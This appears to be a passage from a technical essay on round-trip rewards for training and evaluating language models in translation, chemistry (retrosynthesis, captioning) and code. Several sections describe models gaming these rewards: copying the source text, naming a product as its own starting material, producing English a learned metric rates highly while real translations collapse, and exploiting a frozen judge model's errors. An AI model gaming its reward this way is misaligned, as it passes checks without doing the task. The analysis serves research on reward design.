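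Suppose that in a group of 16 translations, 8 translate back to the original words, 4 translate back to good paraphrases, and 4 are wrong. The rewards in the table are made up for illustration.

| Kind of translation | Reward from wording | Advantage | Reward from meaning | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words return | 0.80 | +0.99 | 0.95 | +0.64 |
| Good paraphrase returns | 0.20 | −0.84 | 0.90 | +0.45 |
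| Wrong | 0.10 | −1.15 | 0.30 | −1.73 |

Training with the wording measure penalises the paraphrases almost as much as the wrong translations, whereas training with the meaning measure reinforces the paraphrases and penalises the wrong translations more strongly.

Vamvas and colleagues found that two ways of preparing training data gave similar BLEU scores for translation into German, but one scored clearly higher on COMET. They think COMET detected rare errors of meaning that BLEU missed.

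Using a learned measure of meaning such as BLEURT as a reward is riskier than using it for a test. When Attia and Fikri rewarded back-translations by their BLEURT score, the smaller NLLB model quickly learned to produce English that BLEURT rated highly, while its translations into Central Aymara collapsed. BLEURT compared only English sentences, so its lack of Aymara knowledge was not the cause. This was one experiment with one language, and other learned measures might work better as rewards. To reduce the risk, a developer could combine a measure of meaning with chrF++, so that a back-translation has to score well on both, and check the forward translations with a third measure.

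### Copies and word-for-word translations

The opposite error is a high reward for a bad translation. In the simplest case, the model is asked to translate English into German but copies the English instead. Back-translation can then return the same English sentence, which earns a perfect reward. A better measure of the distance between the original and returned sentences doesn't help, because the two are identical.

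Translation models sometimes copy their input. Before training, Attia and Fikri's NLLB model returned mostly Friulian when translating a Friulian passage into English, and after training it still left some Friulian words in the translation. They identify copying as a risk and say they monitored for it, but do not report how often it occurred.

Dual learning's fluency score should penalize copies, since a French language model assigns English text a low probability, but the score's weight is only 0.005. Suppose a good translation has a fluency score of −60 and a copy has −200. The copy loses only 0.7 points of reward for fluency, but gains about 28 if it raises the reconstruction score from −30 to −2. This was probably not a problem for Xia and colleagues, because each of their translators could write only the 30,000 most common words of its target language, which would exclude most English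 words from the French output. A modern multilingual model can write in any of its languages, so it needs a stronger safeguard. The DuPO paper does not describe a fluency score or a check of the output language.

A language identifier would catch complete copies, but the output can also be in a closely related language. Gemini 2.5 Flash translates Rumantsch Grischun into German slightly better than it translates Sutsilvan (93.7 compared with 89.8 on COMET). If a developer asked for Sutsilvan and based the reward on how well the output translated back into German, Rumantsch Grischun could earn a higher reward than Sutsilvan. When Vamvas and colleagues ran a classifier for Romansh varieties on Gemini's attempts at Sutsilvan, it recognised only about 17% of them as Sutsilvan. The developer could use the same classifier to reject output that it doesn't recognise as Sutsilvan, although it makes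 mistakes.

Word-for-word translation is harder to detect because the output is in the right language. A good German translation of "It's raining cats and dogs" would be something like "Es regnet in Strömen", which might be translated back as "It's pouring". The literal "Es regnet Katzen und Hunde" is not a German idiom, but it would probably be translated back as the exact original. A reward based on wording would therefore be much higher for the wrong translation. A reward based on meaning would be high for both, which removes the literal translation's advantage but does not penalise it. A German fluency score might penalise it, if the score is sensitive enough to unusual phrases.

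### Other inverse translators

The Romansh results partly support the objection by She and colleagues that using separate models only sidesteps competence asymmetry, since four quite different language models all did worse in the same direction. But the gap also depends on how a model is trained. The small model that Vamvas and colleagues trained on suitable data wrote Romansh far better than Gemini did, and it could serve as the inverse translator in a round trip that starts from Romansh. A developer who only needs fewer false negatives can use such a model even if one task remains harder than the other.

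The drawback is that this approach depends on a model that somebody else has to train, often with human translations. A developer who has a good Romansh-to-German translator could use its German output directly as training data, which may be simpler than using the translator to grade another model.

A stronger inverse translator can also increase false positives, because it may be good at guessing what a poor translation was supposed to mean. Something similar happened on a small scale when "lost contact" became "cut off" in the inverse task. A developer would need to measure how often wrong translations pass, as well as how often correct ones do.

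Using several inverse translators could reduce both errors, rejecting correct translations and accepting wrong ones. Suppose each of three translators passes 70% of correct translations and 10% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote would then pass 78% of correct translations and 3% of wrong ones. Voting should also catch wording that only the model's usual partner can turn back into the original, which dual learning seems to encourage. In practice, the benefit would be smaller because the translators share training data and make some of the same mistakes. All three would also pass an output that simply copies the source text.

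Zhao and colleagues tested round trips that go through a third language. With 200,000 sentence pairs for each pairing of English, French and Spanish, ordinary dual learning raised BLEU scores by 1.9 points on average, and adding the third language raised them by about another 1.5. With 2 million pairs, the gains were 0.5 and 0.4. Part of the extra gain may come from the third language's additional translated sentences. The NIPS reviewer had warned that longer chains make it harder to tell which translator caused an error. This would matter more if the developer used the result to score a single translation.

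When text in the target language is available, a developer can avoid grading translations. In an older method, also called back-translation, a model translates real Romansh text into German, and the developer trains a translator to produce the real Romansh from that German. The model's errors make the German input worse, but the translator still learns to write genuine Romansh. Vamvas and colleagues trained the same translator on data made in each direction. The version trained on real Romansh averaged 42.5 BLEU on German to Romansh, compared with 26.6 for the version trained on Gemini's Romansh and 32.7 for Gemini 3 Pro itself. Native speakers also rated its Romansh much more fluent than Gemini's.

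Attia and Fikri compared back-translation, the older method, with round-trip reinforcement learning and found almost no difference on average. With the smaller model, back-translation scored 36.18 and reinforcement learning scored 36.49. With the larger model, the scores were 38.38 and 38.18. Round-trip reinforcement learning did better on Dyula but worse on Bhojpuri. Its main advantage in their experiment was that it needed only English text, which matters most for languages with little published text.

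## Chemical reactions and molecule descriptions

Chemistry has two pairs of inverse tasks that resemble translation, except that a program can check whether two outputs represent the same molecule. Chemical language models usually write molecules in SMILES, which represents a molecule as a string of characters. Ethanol is CCO, with one letter for each atom except hydrogen, or OCC if written from the other end. Standard software converts both strings to one form, so a reward for recovering a molecule can accept any SMILES string for it, whereas BLEU penalises synonyms in a translation.

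| Task | Input | Output | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction prediction | Starting materials | Main product | Usually one |
| Retrosynthesis | Product | Starting materials | Often several |
| Captioning | Molecule | Description | Many |
| Molecule generation | Description | Molecule | One if the description is specific, otherwise many |

Ethanol reacts with either acetic acid or acetyl chloride to give ethyl acetate. Suppose a developer trains a model on reaction prediction, and it correctly predicts ethyl acetate from ethanol and acetic acid. If the inverse task then proposes ethanol and acetyl chloride, the round trip fails even though both steps were right. If the developer trains retrosynthesis instead, the round trip starts from ethyl acetate, and both sets of starting materials lead back to it. As with Romansh, it is better to start the round trip from the side that makes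 the inverse the easier task.

### Part of the gap comes from the answer key

Models score much higher on reaction prediction than on retrosynthesis. *BioMatrix* (2026) reports that its 4-billion-parameter model found the recorded product in 77.94% of cases and the recorded starting materials in 45.16%. GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI, scored 33% and 8%.

Under these scores, a proposal is correct only if it matches the one set of starting materials in the dataset. In *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on USPTO-50K, a collection of about 50,000 reactions from US patents. Its first proposal matched the record for 57.5% of products. When they gave its proposals to Molecular Transformer, a separate model for reaction prediction, 83.1% led back to the right product. At least a quarter of the proposals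 therefore differed from the record but passed this check. Molecular Transformer makes mistakes, so some of these proposals may not work in a laboratory. Retrosynthesis is probably still the harder task, but by less than the exact-match scores suggest.

### Scoring the original input instead of a reconstruction

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, use both pairs of tasks for training. When the forward task is retrosynthesis, their method (RTRL) takes four steps:

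1. The model reads a product and writes 12 proposals for its starting materials.
2. A frozen copy of the model, which training does not change, reads each proposal with the prompt for reaction prediction.
3. The frozen copy doesn't write a product. A program reads off the probability that the copy gives to each token of the original product.
4. GRPO updates the model, using the average logarithm of these probabilities as the reward.

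With a bonus for correct format, the reward is

r(y) = (1/L) · Σ log p_φ(x_i | x_<i, y) + α·F(y)

Here x is the original input with L tokens, y is the output, and p_φ is the probability from the frozen copy. F is 1 if the output has a valid format and 0 otherwise. Kong and colleagues set α from the lowest average in some trial steps, so that a badly formatted output should never score higher than a well-formatted one. Xia and colleagues had already used log-probabilities in dual learning, but they trained the inverse translator at the same time.

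Suppose the frozen copy gives the original product a probability of 0.3 from proposal A and 0.05 from proposal B. With log-likelihood as the reward, A always scores higher, because ln 0.3 is −1.20 and ln 0.05 is −3.00. If a developer instead sampled one reconstruction from each proposal and rewarded exact matches, A would fail 70% of the time and B 95% of the time. A would get the higher reward in 28.5% of cases and B in 3.5%, and they would tie in the other 68%.

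Ranking by likelihood gives the same order as averaging an unlimited number of inverse attempts, so it removes random error but not bias. If the bias favors a wrong A over a correct B, the order is wrong every time.

The logarithm also changes how GRPO treats correct outputs that the inverse model handles poorly. If the probabilities of recovering the input from three outputs are 0.9, 0.3 and one in a million, using the probabilities as rewards gives advantages of +1.34, −0.27 and −1.07, while using their logarithms gives +0.79, +0.62 and −1.41. With logarithms, training reinforces the middle output because the third output's log probability is so much lower than the other two. A weak inverse model therefore does less harm under this reward, provided that wrong outputs make the original input far less likely than correct ones do.

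A disadvantage of the likelihood is that it applies to only one spelling of the molecule. A model that might write either CCO or OCC divides its probability between them, whereas a check on a written reconstruction could accept both. This division probably matters little under GRPO, because it lowers the scores of all outputs for the same input.

In *RTMol*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) base the reward on a written reconstruction of the molecule. They argue that exact matches alone are too rare early in training, so they add partial credit for structural features that the reconstruction shares with the original. Kong and colleagues compared RTRL with RTMol on the same base model and hardware. RTRL was faster, taking 5 hours 37 minutes compared with 9 hours 14 minutes for RTMol, because it computes a likelihood instead of writing a molecule token by token. On most measures, RTRL was about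 as accurate as RTMol or slightly better.

### Scores in both directions

Kong and colleagues trained three chemical language models (ChemDFM, LlaSMol and Mol-Instructions) and the general model Qwen3-8B. Each run used 20,000 inputs without answers. The table shows exact-match accuracy before and after training.

| Model | Reaction prediction | Retrosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| ChemDFM | 55.9% → 60.1% | 17.1% → 15.1% |
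| LlaSMol | 69.0% → 70.4% | 34.9% → 36.1% |
| Mol-Instructions | 9.6% → 14.8% | 20.2% → 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% → 0.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Training didn't narrow the gap for the two strongest models. ChemDFM's gap grew from 39 to 45 points, and LlaSMol's stayed at 34. The two tasks use different datasets, so these gaps are only rough measures of competence.

ChemDFM's retrosynthesis score fell, but its proposals may not have got worse. In one example, the product is an acid and the recorded starting material is a single ester. The trained model proposed the same ester plus sodium hydroxide, which would help turn the ester into the acid, but the extra chemical makes the answer count as wrong. On average, ChemDFM's proposals became slightly more similar to the recorded starting materials, although fewer matched them exactly.

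Qwen3-8B illustrates a condition that Kong and colleagues state themselves: the model needs some initial competence in both directions, as in dual learning.

Captioning improved most. On ChEBI-20, a set of about 33,000 molecules with descriptions, ChemDFM's captioning score rose from 28.6 to 44.7 on a version of BLEU that counts single words and word pairs. Its accuracy at generating molecules from human descriptions rose only from 54.6% to 55.3%. Before training, it recovered only 17.0% of molecules from its own captions, which means many of the captions that received low rewards were poor. In one example, the base model described a molecule only as "a triglyceride", which fits many molecules. After one round of training, the caption named the acid in the molecule, which makes the molecule recoverable.

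The new caption also claimed that the molecule was a metabolite of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which the human description does not mention. The reward does little to remove such claims, because the inverse model can still recover the structure from a caption that contains a false statement about biology. A second round of training happened to remove this one.

Some human descriptions don't contain enough information to recover the molecule. One dataset describes a molecule by its taste, its smell and the "acrid smoke" it gives off when heated. On a dataset of this kind, Chen and colleagues found that their trained model recovered fewer than 0.1% of molecules from the human descriptions and 2.7% from its own descriptions. The first figure is low mostly because the human descriptions lack information, not because the model is bad at the task.

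ChemDFM's round-trip scores for reactions are harder to explain. It recovered the original starting materials after predicting a product and working back in 54.7% of cases before training and 82.1% afterwards. But when given the true product, it recovered the recorded starting materials in only 17.1% of cases. If these figures describe the same reactions, most of the successful round trips went through a wrong product. Alternatively, ChemDFM's two directions may be swapped in the published table, since its score for the round trip that starts from the product is only 3.2%. Until someone settles this, the rise to 82.1% is weak evidence that the model improved at chemistry.

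### How much the round trip contributed

Kong and colleagues also trained ChemDFM with entropy minimisation, which rewards only confidence. The model's captioning score rose to 39.0, about two thirds of the improvement that RTRL achieved. In molecule generation, entropy minimisation reached 54.9% and RTRL 55.3%, a difference of about 13 molecules on a test set of about 3,300. The round trip seems to have helped captioning more than rewarding confidence alone did, but for molecule generation the evidence is too weak to tell. Kong and colleagues report no comparison with random rewards.

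Results were similar with labelled data. After ordinary training on labelled examples, ChemDFM scored 38.5 on captioning. GRPO with a reward based only on the labels raised this to 41.8, and adding the round-trip reward raised it to 49.2. In retrosynthesis, GRPO with the label-based reward left the score at 31.1%, and adding the round-trip reward raised it to 32.3%.

The results for RTMol need a similar caution, because it also trains molecule generation on labelled data (descriptions with known molecules). On a test of 100 molecules, Chen and colleagues report that ChemDFM's exact-match rate rose from 19% to 28% for round trips from molecule to caption and back, and from 24% to 54% for molecule generation. But when they kept the labelled training and left out the round-trip training, 30% of round trips succeeded, slightly more than with the full method. The full method produced more valid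 molecules (98% compared with 94%), and its reconstructions were more similar to the originals on average.

### Proposing the product as its own ingredient

A model can avoid the task of retrosynthesis by naming the product as its own starting material, much as a translation model can copy the source sentence. Kong and colleagues saw this copying mainly in retrosynthesis. To prevent it, they give the format bonus only to answers that contain several distinct, valid molecules. They report that ChemDFM scored 32.3% with the bonus and 15.7% without it.

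That comparison may exaggerate the effect. The 32.3% matches the score of the model trained with labels, while the model trained without labels scored 15.1% even with the bonus. If the run without the bonus also had no labels, the missing labels could explain the whole difference.

Requiring several molecules may also reject correct answers, because some reactions in the dataset have only one recorded starting material. A model that learns to avoid single-molecule answers might add a chemical such as sodium hydroxide just to satisfy the rule.

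### What freezing the inverse model does

Kong and colleagues freeze the inverse model so that the same output always gets the same reward. If both models changed together, it would be harder to tell whether a higher reward came from a better output or from looser scoring by the inverse model. Freezing also stops the inverse model from adapting to patterns in the forward model's outputs, as the translation models in dual learning probably did. But the inverse model's mistakes then affect the reward throughout training. If it wrongly predicts that two chemicals react to give a certain product, training reinforces that reaction every time the forward model proposes it.

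The second half of the experiment by Lan and colleagues illustrates this risk. They trained their retrosynthesis model further with a reward from the frozen Molecular Transformer. A proposal received 1 if it matched the record and also led back to the product, 0.8 if it only matched the record, 0.2 if it only led back to the product, and −1 if it did neither. The share of first proposals that led back to the product rose from 83.1% to 90.1%, but the share that exactly matched the record rose only from 57.5% to 57.9%. With a different set of rewards, the share that led back to the product reached 93.8%, but exact matches fell to 48.7%.

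Since Molecular Transformer supplied both the training reward and the test score, part of these gains could come from proposals that exploit its errors. Round-trip scores also depend on details of the test. Lan and colleagues report a round-trip score of 65.6% for LocalRetro, an older system, while *RetroDFM-R* (2025) reports one above 87.7%, although both evaluations used Molecular Transformer.

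Lan and colleagues therefore also asked organic chemists to rank proposals for 131 products without knowing their source. The chemists preferred the trained model's proposal to the recorded starting materials in 71.8% of cases. This is good evidence that many proposals that differ from the record are plausible. It doesn't show that the reward made them better, because the chemists didn't compare them with proposals the model made before this training.

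In the iterative version of RTRL, the improved model becomes the new frozen copy after each pass through the data, and the two tasks exchange roles. Training retrosynthesis needs only products, and training reaction prediction needs only starting materials, which can come from different reactions than the products. Kong and colleagues ran four rounds, and both directions improved before levelling off. However, their reaction runs used labels, so the results don't show how well alternation works without labels. In a separate test on molecules and descriptions, the model wrote its own training descriptions, and progress was less steady.

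Alternation lets a better forward model become a better judge, but it can also pass on errors. If a model learns a false reaction from one frozen copy, the next copy starts with the same error. RTMol limits this risk by using labelled examples to keep correcting the model that judges the captions.

Kong and colleagues also acknowledge that their reward favours reliable answers over varied ones. If the frozen copy gives ethyl acetate a probability of 0.9 from acetic acid and 0.6 from acetyl chloride, training favours acetic acid even though both are right. They say retrosynthesis outputs remained diverse, but give no measurement. They expect more trouble when many molecules fit a request, such as one for any molecule with a certain property, because the model could keep giving the same few safe answers. Chemists often want several routes to a product because the easiest one to predict may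 need an expensive ingredient or give a poor yield, neither of which the reward measures.

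## Writing, describing and running code

Chemistry software can tell whether two strings represent the same molecule. A developer can run two programs on the same inputs and see whether they behave alike, so programs with hardly any text in common can count as equal.

Code has two pairs of inverse tasks. A model can write a program from a description or describe a program. It can also predict a program's output from its input or find an input that produces a given output. In both pairs, running the code replaces some of the model's judgement, but not always where that judgement is weak.

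### CRUXEval: predicting outputs and finding inputs

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tested the second pair on 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, wrote the functions and inputs, and the researchers ran the functions to get the outputs. They kept only functions that a good programmer could work through in about a minute without taking notes.

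One function removes every "a" from the end of a string, then every "e". Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa", because the string ends in "e" and the first step removes nothing. GPT-4 wrongly predicted "xxxx". But when asked for an input that returns "xxxxaa", it gave "xxxxaae", which works. The original input also works, as does "xxxxaa" followed by ten e's. Gu and colleagues run the function on the proposed input and accept any input that gives the required output. If they had required the original input, they would have wrongly rejected GPT-4's answer.

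The table shows accuracy on a single attempt, with and without written-out reasoning.

| Model | Output, no reasoning | Input, no reasoning | Output, with reasoning | Input, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.4% | 67.1% | 81.9% | 74.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.0% | 49.2% | 63.3% | 49.1% |
| Code Llama 34B | 41.1% | 46.5% | 46.0% | 50.4% |

Without reasoning, GPT-4 was slightly better at finding an input that makes a function return a given output than at predicting the output for a given input, perhaps because several inputs can be right. Reasoning helped it more with predicting outputs, since a model can follow a function line by line, and GPT-4 became better at that than at finding inputs.

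As on MATH-500, failures in the two directions were often on different problems. With reasoning, GPT-4 failed all ten attempts to predict the output for 54 functions and all ten attempts to find an input for 65, but only 22 functions were in both groups. It predicted the output correctly at least once for the other 43 functions where it never found an input.

### When accepting any input is safe

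If a developer trains a model to find inputs, as in Absolute Zero, and accepts any input that works, then s is 1 and f is 0, and no model has to do the inverse task.

The same rule would be a mistake when training a model to predict outputs. Suppose the model wrongly answers "xxxx" for the function above and is then asked for any input that returns "xxxx". It can give "xxxx" itself, so the wrong answer passes. Requiring the original input, "xxxxaaee", would reject the wrong answer, but it would also reject the correct one, "xxxxaa", whenever the model gave "xxxxaae" instead. The developer can avoid both errors by running the function on the original input to get the correct output, which makes the round trip unnecessary.

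### Later models

The gap persists in newer models. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, they predicted 54.21% of outputs and 46.88% of inputs correctly. The gap was 7 points on the less complex problems and 8 on the more complex ones, where accuracy in both directions was far lower.

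Training can make a model much better at predicting what code does without making it better at writing code. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model. Adding step-by-step records of running Python programs to the training data raised the model's output prediction score on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

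Lossless compression is a purer test of competence, because the compressed text contains everything needed to recover the original. In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) tested 15 open models with up to 33 billion parameters on four standard algorithms. Each model received the code for compressing or decompressing a text and, depending on the task, had to follow or invert it to work out the result without running anything. The table shows how often QwQ-32B, the strongest model, succeeded in at least one of five attempts.

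| Algorithm | Compress, following the code | Compress, inverting the code | Decompress, following the code | Decompress, inverting the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-length | 57.6% | 66.8% | 53.2% | 61.2% |
| Arithmetic | 27.6% | 41.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| LZW | 18.0% | 18.7% | 12.6% | 15.4% |
| Huffman | 0% | 0% | 7.9% | 11.1% |

QwQ-32B inverted the code at least as well as it followed it, probably because it had learned these well-known algorithms in training and relied little on the code in the prompt. Its performance differed more between compressing and decompressing. With arithmetic coding, it was much better at compressing, but with Huffman coding it could decompress and not compress.

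Part of the gap for arithmetic coding, which turns a text into a number between 0 and 1, comes from the scoring. Maveli and colleagues count a compression as correct if the number is within 0.001 of the right one, but they require decompression to produce the exact text. A number off by 0.001 would usually decompress to a different text, so some compressions scored as correct may not contain the information needed to recover the input.

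### Describing code and writing it again

Execution can also help to grade descriptions of code, which have no tests of their own. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, have a model describe a piece of code in at most 128 characters. They then remove the code from its file, have the same model write it again from the description, and run the unit tests. Their measure, round-trip correctness (RTC), is

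RTC(x) = E_{y∼M(x)} [ E_{x̂∼M⁻¹(y)} [ sim(x̂, x) ] ]

Here x is the original code, y is a description of it written by the model M, and x̂ is the code M writes from y. The value of sim is 1 if x̂ passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, and E is an average. The inner average is the recovery rate of one description, and the outer one averages over descriptions. In practice, the researchers sampled three descriptions and one new piece of code from each.

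In one of their examples, the original code reads the oldest item in a queue, and the new code removes that item. The queue drops its oldest item at the next step anyway, so the two versions behave alike and the new one passes, although a comparison of the texts would count this as a difference. The other two descriptions failed, one because it left out a condition and the other because it was wrong, so the RTC was 1/3.

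Allamanis and colleagues compared RTC, across seven models, with ordinary accuracy at writing programs from human descriptions. The two measures had a correlation of 0.96 on both HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and ARCADE, a set of data-science tasks. But RTC was much lower than ordinary accuracy. DeepSeekCoder-33B solved 75.6% of the HumanEval problems, and its RTC was 40.2%. The human descriptions include example inputs and outputs, which the models were not asked to write, and the models' descriptions also contained errors.

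A model can sometimes write the missing code without a useful description, because the function's name or the surrounding lines indicate what the code should do. To measure this, the researchers replaced the description with "TODO: Implement." Gemini Nano 2's score on HumanEval fell only from 18.9% to 15.2%, so most of its successes did not depend on the description it had written. They call the difference, 3.7 points, the "lift". Lift is useful for comparing models, but subtracting the same 15.2% from the reward of every description would leave GRPO's advantages unchanged.

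### A correct description that fails

Suppose the original function removes repeated numbers from a list and returns the second largest of those that remain. For [5, 3, 5], it returns 3. The model describes it correctly as "Return the second-largest distinct number". The table shows what could happen next for two test inputs.

| Description | New code | Result for [1, 2, 3] | Result for [5, 3, 5] | Verdict |
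|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Finds the largest number, then the largest below it | 2 | 3 | Passes |
| Correct | Sorts the list but forgets to remove repeats | 2 | 5 | Fails |
| Wrong: "Return the second-largest number, counting repeats" | Sorts the list and keeps repeats | 2 | 5 | Fails |

The first program may look nothing like the original, but running it shows that the two are equivalent. In the second row, the description is correct but the model fails to follow it. Execution correctly detects the bug in the resulting program, and the description gets a low reward. This false negative comes from competence asymmetry, so better tests would not remove it.

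If the only test input were [1, 2, 3], all three would pass. The correct description would no longer be penalised, but the wrong one would get the same reward.

Writing several programs from each description would reduce the effect of occasional bugs but not of a recurring one. A description such as "Remove repeats, sort, return the item before last" might pass nearly every time because it spells out the steps. Training would then favour it over the equally correct original description, much as it can favour literal translations.

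A stronger model could write the code instead, but there is a risk that it would infer a function's purpose even from a poor description. Allamanis and colleagues used one model for both steps because they wanted to compare models, and a model that writes good code could score badly if a different model gave it poor descriptions.

Tests often check little of what code does. Allamanis and colleagues sampled pieces of code from open-source projects, choosing only code that the projects' tests ran. They could delete about 40% of these pieces without changing any test result. They had to discard those pieces because even a useless description of them could have passed.

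Developers can add tests more easily than they can remove a model's weakness. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that models' accuracy on tests they had written exceeded their accuracy on the true tests by up to 40%. The gap was at most 5% when the models supplied only random inputs and a correct solution produced the outputs. A round trip that starts from code is like the second case, since the developer can run the original program on as many new inputs as needed. Random inputs can still miss rare cases, such as an empty list.

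### IdentityChain and wrong programs that pass

A round trip can also start from a description, but then there is less to compare by running code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduced IdentityChain, a framework in which a model writes a program from a human description, describes that program, and writes a second program from its own description. IdentityChain compares the two programs' outputs on the test inputs, and can continue for more rounds. After the first step, the researchers replaced informative function names with "func" so that the names could not reveal the program's purpose.

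The table shows results on HumanEvalPlus, a version of HumanEval with more tests.

| Model | First program correct | Same behaviour after one round | Same behaviour through five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 84.0% | 76.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.8% | 56.4% | 50.3% |
| StarChat-Beta (15B) | 25.2% | 19.6% | 11.0% |
| Code Llama-Instruct (7B) | 16.0% | 17.8% | 14.1% |

GPT-3.5 wrote almost as many correct programs as GPT-4, but its round trips failed far more often. At least a fifth of GPT-3.5's correct programs must have failed the first round trip, even if every program that passed it was correct.

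GPT-4's results show the opposite error. More of its programs passed the first round than were correct, so at least 36% of its wrong programs must have passed. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the same calculation gives at least 58%. Wrong programs can pass because IdentityChain compares the second program only with the first, not with the human description. A wrong program can be easy to describe and write again, so a model can be self-consistent and inaccurate, as Min and colleagues point out.

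IdentityChain therefore measures consistency and would be a poor reward for writing programs. Comparing the model's description with the human-written one would include the original request in the check again, but it would also reintroduce the problem of comparing wording.

The same experiment gives better evidence about grading descriptions. Human judges decided whether each of GPT-3.5's descriptions matched the program it described. The share of test outputs on which the original and regenerated programs agreed had a correlation of 0.46 with the judges' verdicts, compared with 0.18 for CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code. The 0.46 is more relevant to a reward than RTC's correlation of 0.96, which shows only that the score can rank whole models, because GRPO has to rank single outputs for the same input. The round trip seems to be a moderate guide for doing that.

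Some of the disagreement came from descriptions with errors that did not affect the new program. GPT-3.5 often described a program correctly but added a wrong example of its output, and the judges counted such descriptions as wrong. A model can ignore the example and still write the right program, just as it can recover the right molecule from a caption with a false claim about a bacterium.

### From evaluation to training

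The evidence on these round trips between code and descriptions covers only their use in evaluation. A limited search found no training method published in 2025 or 2026 that uses them as a reward.

Developers have less need for such a reward when the task is writing programs. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the reward on execution whenever tests are available, but warns that this feedback is often sparse. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found that test-based rewards stayed near zero on harder tasks for most outputs of the diffusion models it trained. A round trip that ends with writing a difficult program would have the same problem, because few descriptions would lead to a program that passes.

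Related methods use only parts of the idea. *QueCos*, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), rewards a model for expanding a search query in a way that helps a search system find the right code. The system has to recognise the code, not write it. *InverseCoder* (2024) trains a model on instructions it wrote itself for existing code, much as back-translation trains on real text in the target language. After training, its models could more often write a program, describe it, and then write an equivalent program from the description. The paper suggests that a smaller gap between writing and describing code may explain their better performance. But a model that improved only at writing code could also do this more often, so the result does not show that the gap shrank.

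Anyone who trains on RTC would also have to prevent copying, as in translation and retrosynthesis. Allamanis and colleagues warn that a model could learn to repeat the code instead of describing it. Their 128-character limit on descriptions would prevent this for long passages, but some of the pieces they sampled from open-source projects were as short as 32 characters. The function in the example above would also fit, since "return sorted(set(nums))[-2]" is 28 characters long.
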